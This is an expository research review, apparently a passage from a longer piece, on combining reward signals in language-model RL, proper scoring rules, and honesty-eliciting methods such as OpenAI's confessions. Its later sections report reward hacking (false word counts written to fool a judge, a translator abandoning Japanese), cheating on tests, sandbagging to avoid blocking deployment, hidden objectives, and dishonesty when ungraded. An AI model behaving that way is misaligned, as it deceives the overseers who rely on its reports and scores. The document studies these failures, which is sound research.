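The most serious limitation is that the gate needs a correctness check the developer can trust. With λ at 1, a brief wrong answer that the checker mistakenly accepts earns a reward of 1, twice as much as a correct long one. Moya and colleagues proved that a developer can't detect such errors from the checker's verdicts alone, so the developer would still have to audit some accepted answers. A diagnosis without a scan or any later confirmation may have no suitable check to use as a gate.

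### Putting the rewards on one scale

Separate standardization did badly in Li and colleagues' tests, but it was designed for a different problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) point out in *MO-GRPO* that a reward with a large standard deviation can outweigh the others when GRPO adds them up. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

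They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model learned to score well on readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its translations was a sentence in simple English. A separate AI judge preferred the GRPO model's output to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were standardized separately. Neither reward described a good translation by itself, so giving them equal influence was close to what the developers wanted. In Li and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the rewards already had the same scale, and giving them equal influence caused the problem.

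GDPO also standardizes each reward separately, then rescales the total across the whole batch. In the earlier two-answer example, GRPO gave the same advantage for earning one reward or both. GDPO gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both before the final rescaling.

Leaving out the division by the spread is not always a good substitute. When Liu and colleagues did this in a tool-use task, a small Qwen model never learned the required format. It formatted 0% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO. This is a problem for developers who also want honest probabilities, because Bereket and Leskovec, as well as Ye and colleagues, found that the division distorts those probabilities.

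The spread of a total also depends on how correlated the rewards are. Two rewards that each have a standard deviation of 1 have a total with a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated, so GRPO shrinks its updates more when the rewards are correlated. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps this adjustment but bases it on correlations, so that a reward measured on a large scale doesn't dominate it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that standardizing rewards still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other's updates.

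### Setting limits instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to set a limit, such as allowing at most 1% of answers to recommend an unsafe treatment, than to choose a weight. Constrained methods give each limit a multiplier that grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once it complies, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that if training could choose any probability distribution over answers, the problem would be concave in the policy and linear in the multipliers, so it would have no local optimum worse than the global one. But a real policy is limited to the distributions its network can represent, and it is trained only on the answers it generates.

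GRPO's division also distorts the balance between rewards and penalties. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer adds up the reward and the penalties before dividing, each term's influence is its multiplier times its standard deviation. Suppose the policy succeeds at its task half the time and breaks a limit 1% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so with equal multipliers the limit has about a fifth of the task's influence. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, which rescales every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead standardize each term before applying the multipliers. In a grid game, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, this kept policies closer to their limits without hurting performance.

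*Faithful GRPO* (2026) takes the same approach with models that reason about images. It notes that fixed multipliers produce one compromise between the rewards and can't enforce a limit, while adaptive multipliers give the most weight to whichever limit the policy is violating most.

These methods differ from the constrained rule that Li and colleagues tested, which added the rewards before standardizing them and set its target for the auxiliary reward. A developer could instead require a minimum rate of correct answers and reward brevity as long as the policy meets that minimum. Unlike a gate, which applies to every answer, the minimum applies to the average, so a policy could meet it by doing well on easy cases and guessing on hard ones.

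### Why the theorem on proper rules still holds

A sum of proper scoring rules rewards truthful reporting because the truthful report maximizes the expected score under every rule. The two rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking* have different best actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to their sum. Averaging the rewards failed because the policy maximized a total that favored guessing. The theorem also requires the agent to maximize the total, and the policy trained with the 0.9/0.1 weighting didn't do this, even though its total favored correctness.

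By contrast, adding the correctness reward of Damani and colleagues or the format penalties of Ye and colleagues to a proper score does not change which probability is best to state.

Giving the other rewards only to answers that pass the correctness check doesn't make a report truthful. If the checker accepts both "probably a stone, about 70%" and "this is a stone", a brevity bonus still rewards the model for leaving out the 70%.

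It would be worse to put a confidence score behind the gate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus a calibration bonus of 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the stated confidence, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that believes its answer has a probability p of being right expects

p(2 − (1 − q)²),

which is highest at q = 1 for every belief above zero. The bonus is a Brier score with the penalty for confident errors removed, so the model should always claim to be certain.

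The developer can avoid this by gating brevity but applying the Brier score to every answer, right or wrong. For any given answer, the gated part then doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence to state is again p. The gated reward also has to be large enough. If a correct long answer earns only 0.5, as it does with λ at 1, a model whose best long answer has less than a 50% chance of being right scores higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Doubling the gated reward removes that incentive.

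## Asking for a richer report, or for a separate honest one

A developer can gate the brevity bonus and still get an honest confidence, because the confidence is a separate part of the report with its own score. More generally, a developer can leave the graders as they are and ask the agent for more than one answer, so that graders with conflicting rules no longer score the same words or the same number.

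### Reporting the whole belief

When one grader rewarded the mean time for the stone to pass and another rewarded the median, the best single number was a compromise of 0.905 weeks. Specifying which summary to report fixes this only if every grader rewards that summary. If the agent instead reports its whole distribution, the first grader can calculate the mean and apply squared error, and the second can calculate the median and apply absolute error. Reporting its true belief then minimizes both expected penalties, so it also minimizes their sum, whatever the weights or units.

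These two graders check only the mean and the median, so any other distribution with the same mean and median would score equally well. Adding a small amount of a strictly proper score for the whole distribution makes the honest distribution the only one that scores best in expectation. Graders can then compute any summary from the report, even the variance, which has no strictly consistent score of its own. They can also apply their own thresholds for answering. A stated 70% counts as an answer for a lenient grader and as "I don't know" for one that requires 75%.

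A richer report restores the premise that all the rules concern the same quantity. It doesn't help with a grader that scores against the wrong reference or gives a bonus for confidence.

### Good for one reader, bad for another

Real models give imperfect forecasts, and a forecaster that does well under one proper rule can serve some readers badly. Kleinberg and colleagues measure this with *regret*, the forecaster's total penalty minus the total penalty for someone who states the overall frequency every time. For a reader who acts on the forecasts, regret is what they would have earned by relying on the overall frequency minus what they actually earned.

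Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a stone. The forecaster always says 0% or 100%, and is right for 80% of the patients with a stone and 80% of those without. Its total Brier penalty is 200, compared with 250 for saying 50% every time, so its regret is −50. For one doctor, missing a stone is much worse than treating a healthy patient. Treating scores 0.9 if there is a stone and −0.1 if not, while not treating scores −0.9 if there is a stone and 0.1 if not. The doctor should therefore treat whenever the probability of a stone is above 10%.

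| Forecasts | Brier penalty | Doctor's earnings | Doctor's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 250 | 400 | 0 |
| Always 0% or 100%, right for 80% | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| The same forecasts, softened to 20% or 80% | 160 | 400 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the overall frequency on the Brier score but loses the doctor 100 points. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper rule, some forecasts do as well as the overall frequency under that rule but leave another reader with regret that grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, T.

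Calibrated forecasts protect every reader, because if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no reader's regret can exceed four times the total calibration error. But calibration is hard to guarantee when outcomes can follow any pattern. Over T rounds, no method can keep the worst-case calibration error below the order of T^0.528, whereas a forecaster who knows the reader's payoffs can keep regret to the order of √T.

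Kleinberg and colleagues therefore target regret directly, defining *U-calibration error* as the largest regret under any bounded proper rule. They give a randomized method whose expected error over T forecasts is on the order of √T. Ignoring constants, that is 100 points over 10,000 forecasts, or 0.01 points per forecast. One sequence of forecasts can serve all these readers, with regret growing at the same rate as if the forecaster had known each reader's payoffs. Measuring the error is also manageable, because the worst single-threshold rule always has at least half of the maximum regret. The guarantee does not cover the logarithmic score, which has no bound.

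With more than two outcomes, forecasts can be well calibrated for each diagnosis separately and still leave some reader with large regret. Kleinberg and colleagues found a method for K outcomes that limits each reader's expected regret to order K√T. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the expected regret of whichever reader does worst. Luo and Senapati (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, proved that the best possible order is √(KT), which is ten times smaller for 100 diagnoses. For proper rules whose penalties can't change abruptly with the forecast, regret can be limited to logarithmic growth in T.

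Beating the overall frequency is a low standard for a model that has read the patient's notes. An *omnipredictor* must meet a higher one. It uses the features of each case, and once the reader converts its predictions into actions, they do about as well as the best model in a chosen class, for every loss function in a given family. Kleinberg and colleagues cite work that builds omnipredictors from predictors calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases.

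### Training models to report distributions

If the possible answers are fixed in advance, a model can put a probability on each, as *Laya* does. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes Laya's reward, which is a sum of scoring rules applied to the whole distribution. Two of them, the logarithmic and spherical scores, apply to every question. When the options are levels on a rubric, a third rule also penalizes probability placed on levels far from the correct one. All three rules are proper, so their sum is too.

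Training can remove this advantage if it rewards only one answer drawn from the distribution. Suppose the model puts probability r on a stone, and the developer draws an answer with those odds and gives 1 point if it is right. The expected reward is then the linear score, so the model learns to report certainty.

*SanSi* (2026), another model that chooses among fixed options, avoids this by subtracting the drawn answer's stated probability from the reward. If it puts 70% on a stone and draws "stone", the reward is 0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, the updates improve the Brier score. This depends on the training update treating the deduction as fixed when it adjusts the probabilities, which moves the report toward 0.7 when the belief is 0.7. An ideal agent with the same belief that simply maximized this reward would report 0.6, because a flatter distribution reduces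 the average deduction.

Over three training runs, SanSi's accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for ordinary supervised training. Its calibration error was lower each time, though the difference was small in two of the runs. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that a developer who knows the right option should score the whole distribution without drawing an answer, since this has the same optimum and no sampling noise. Drawing answers makes sense when the developer sees only the result of the action taken.

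Most questions don't come with a list of options. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write several different answers, each with its own confidence. In the paper's opening example, a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers and honest confidences, an answer with a chance p of being right adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model does best by listing the three answers it considers most likely.

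The table compares this method with the single-answer version, RLCR. To get three answers from the RLCR model, the team sampled it three times.

| Task | Trained to give | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | Calibration error of top answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
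| HotpotQA, evidence missing | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, evidence missing | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The sets contained more correct answers and took fewer than half as many tokens. But on medical diagnosis, the accuracy of the first answer fell by 12 percentage points. The RLCR model did worse still when asked for three answers without retraining, with 0.49 correct answers per set and 32% accuracy for the first.

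Calibration got worse on HotpotQA because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. That total implies that the right answer is certainly in the set, when it was there only 27% of the time. Puri and colleagues found that training never corrected this tendency, even though the reward favored a lower total.

### Fitting a proper rule to the graders

A developer can replace an improper grader with the closest proper rule instead of asking for a richer report. Lu and colleagues did this for the instructor's and the language model's scores of students' homework reviews.

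Their method builds on an earlier one by Wu and Hartline. A language model condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, it decides whether a student's review agrees with it, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. Lu and colleagues assume that a student either knows for certain whether a point holds or knows only how often it holds across submissions, and they treat silence as a report of that frequency.

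Each point therefore needs only six scores, one for each combination of three possible reports and two possible truths. The rule is proper if a student who knows the answer can't gain by hiding or reversing it, and a student who knows only the frequency can't gain by guessing. The total score is the sum of the scores for all the points. The method uses the rule that meets these conditions with the smallest mean squared difference from the reference scores. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent won't get stuck at a poor local solution.

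The fitted rule has to differ from the instructor's scoring wherever the instructor rewards guessing. Suppose the base case is correct in 80% of submissions, and the instructor gives 1 point for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for none. A student who hasn't checked expects 0.8 points for writing that the base case is correct and 0.5 for giving no verdict. A proper rule has to remove that advantage by giving more points for no verdict or fewer for a correct guess, and either change moves it away from the instructor's scores.

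Lu and colleagues tested the method on 516 student reviews from two algorithms classes, which the instructor had scored from 0 to 10. The fitted rule had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the average score, and its correlation with the instructor's scores was 0.72. Wu and Hartline's best rule, which is proper but not fitted to the instructor, had a correlation of 0.29. The language-model judge, which is not proper and was not fitted to these scores either, had a correlation of 0.55.

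Nearly half of the variation in the instructor's scores remained unexplained. Some of it is probably noise, some may reflect qualities missing from the list of points, and some may be a reward for guessing, which no proper rule could reproduce. The experiment doesn't separate these. The fitted rule gave little weight to points about clarity and structure, so a developer who cares about readable answers would need another way to reward them.

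The method restores the premise that each rule is proper. If the language model reads the instructor's reviews correctly, the rule stays proper as long as the model misreads each of the student's verdicts less than half the time. Even when misreadings are more common, a student who knows nothing can't expect to score higher than by answering "I don't know". The assumption about certainty is more restrictive. The fitted rule has no separate score for "probably a stone, about 70%", so it can't reward an agent for choosing those words over "this is a stone". Lu and colleagues didn't train a model against the rule, and a policy in training might find phrasings that the language model misreads more often.

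### A second report that only honesty affects

OpenAI's *confessions* method keeps the usual mix of rewards for the main answer and adds a second report with its own reward. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions and constraints the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one, and describe any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty.

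Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has no reason to hide one. The confession's reward also never affects the training of the answer. If it did, a model might get more reward by giving a bad answer that is easy to confess to, much as training on the Brier score alone rewarded deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

In the kidney-stone case, the graders might still push the main answer towards "this is a stone". The model could then report in the confession that it put the probability at 70% and left other causes of the pain out of the main answer. The premises of the sum theorem have to hold only for the confession, which has one grader and one aim.

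OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, which appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model misbehaved half the time, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

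One experiment used the same weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, as in "(12)", whatever the true count was. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the main answer, but the model confessed to them increasingly often, eventually in nearly 100% of cases.

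### Why an imperfect honesty grader can be enough

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by what is easiest for the model. Suppose an honest coding solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a cheating one has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A false denial might also fool the confession's grader half the time, but the model can instead point to the line where it cheated. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

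The argument assumes that the model knows it cheated. If it is unsure, the grader's errors determine how sure it must be for confessing to earn more than denying. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of true confessions and true denials, 50% of false denials, and 10% of false confessions. If the model believes it broke an instruction with probability p, confessing earns 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) on average and denying earns 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p). Confessing earns more only when p is above two thirds. If the grader accepted false confessions as often as false denials, this threshold would fall to one half.

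Graders can be unreliable at recognizing honesty. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), three large models judged whether a source was honest by comparing its reports with a verified record. They reliably caught liars but often judged honest sources dishonest, and how often they did so depended on irrelevant details such as which letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer in one token, so they might do better with room to reason. Training a specialized detector may not solve the problem. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 found that fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat prompted models on new kinds of lie, and that larger prompted models often did better.

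It is also unclear how much of the improvement in OpenAI's confessions came from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed an objective instead of saying that it was unsure. However, the tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, not to lie in its confession, so more thorough self-checking could produce the same gain.

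On a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, confessions seemed to get worse after training. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions in a confession honestly without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

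### Later tests of self-reports

Other teams have trained models to report on themselves without OpenAI's separate rewards. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised examples in which a model either admits that an answer was false or stands by a true one. When they later questioned models with hidden objectives, the trained models almost always admitted to them, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Models without this training lied and scored 0. However, the training examples included false answers, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the method makes models get more facts wrong on similar questions.

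Evidence is mixed on whether training a separate honest persona works better than making the whole model more honest. In tests by Anthropic, described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, general honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts raised it to 65%. Training separate honest personas did worse than these simple methods. But *Split Personality Training* trained an honest persona into a model, and it detected reward hacks with 96% accuracy on an auditing benchmark. The tests differ too much to show which approach is better.

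A model can also fail to report a rule because it can't put the rule into words. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to avoid five ingredients in recipes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. Yet when asked to list its constraints, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five ingredients, down from 0.48 before training. It answered more accurately when asked about a specific ingredient, so its main difficulty was listing the rules unprompted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found something similar with models that censor certain topics. No honesty technique removed all the false answers, but when asked to classify their own answers, the models were good at identifying the false ones.

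Specific questions can prompt false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with hidden quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question. A comparison model with no implanted quirk also produced a detailed, sinister-sounding confession, and its content largely followed the question. A developer who only counts confessions would miss such errors.

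Honesty in one channel may not carry over to others if the model is honest only because it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of an OpenAI reasoning model different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A version from late in training broke its promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, far less often than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Such a model might confess during training and stop once it concluded that nobody was grading its confessions.

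### When the reader needs one plain answer

A patient who asks whether to go to the hospital may not want a probability distribution, three diagnoses or a list of the answer's faults, so someone still has to turn the richer report into a single recommendation. If the developer uses a fixed rule, such as recommending a visit whenever the stated probability of a dangerous cause is above 5%, the agent can report its belief without choosing the threshold. Others can then inspect the threshold and change it without retraining the agent.

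This works only if the reward for the stated belief does not depend on what the rule does with it. If raters' scores for the recommendation also train the stated probability, the agent can gain by misstating its belief to change the decision, like the surgeon who valued an operation. Separating the two rewards prevents this, but then the raters' preferences can influence the recommendation only through the rule.

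Even with confessions, the graders' conflicting rules still apply to the plain answer. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not prevent it, so a patient who reads only "this is a stone" is no better informed than before. A monitoring system could use the confession to decide whether to hold back the answer or add a warning, but then a false confession could delay or weaken a sound answer.
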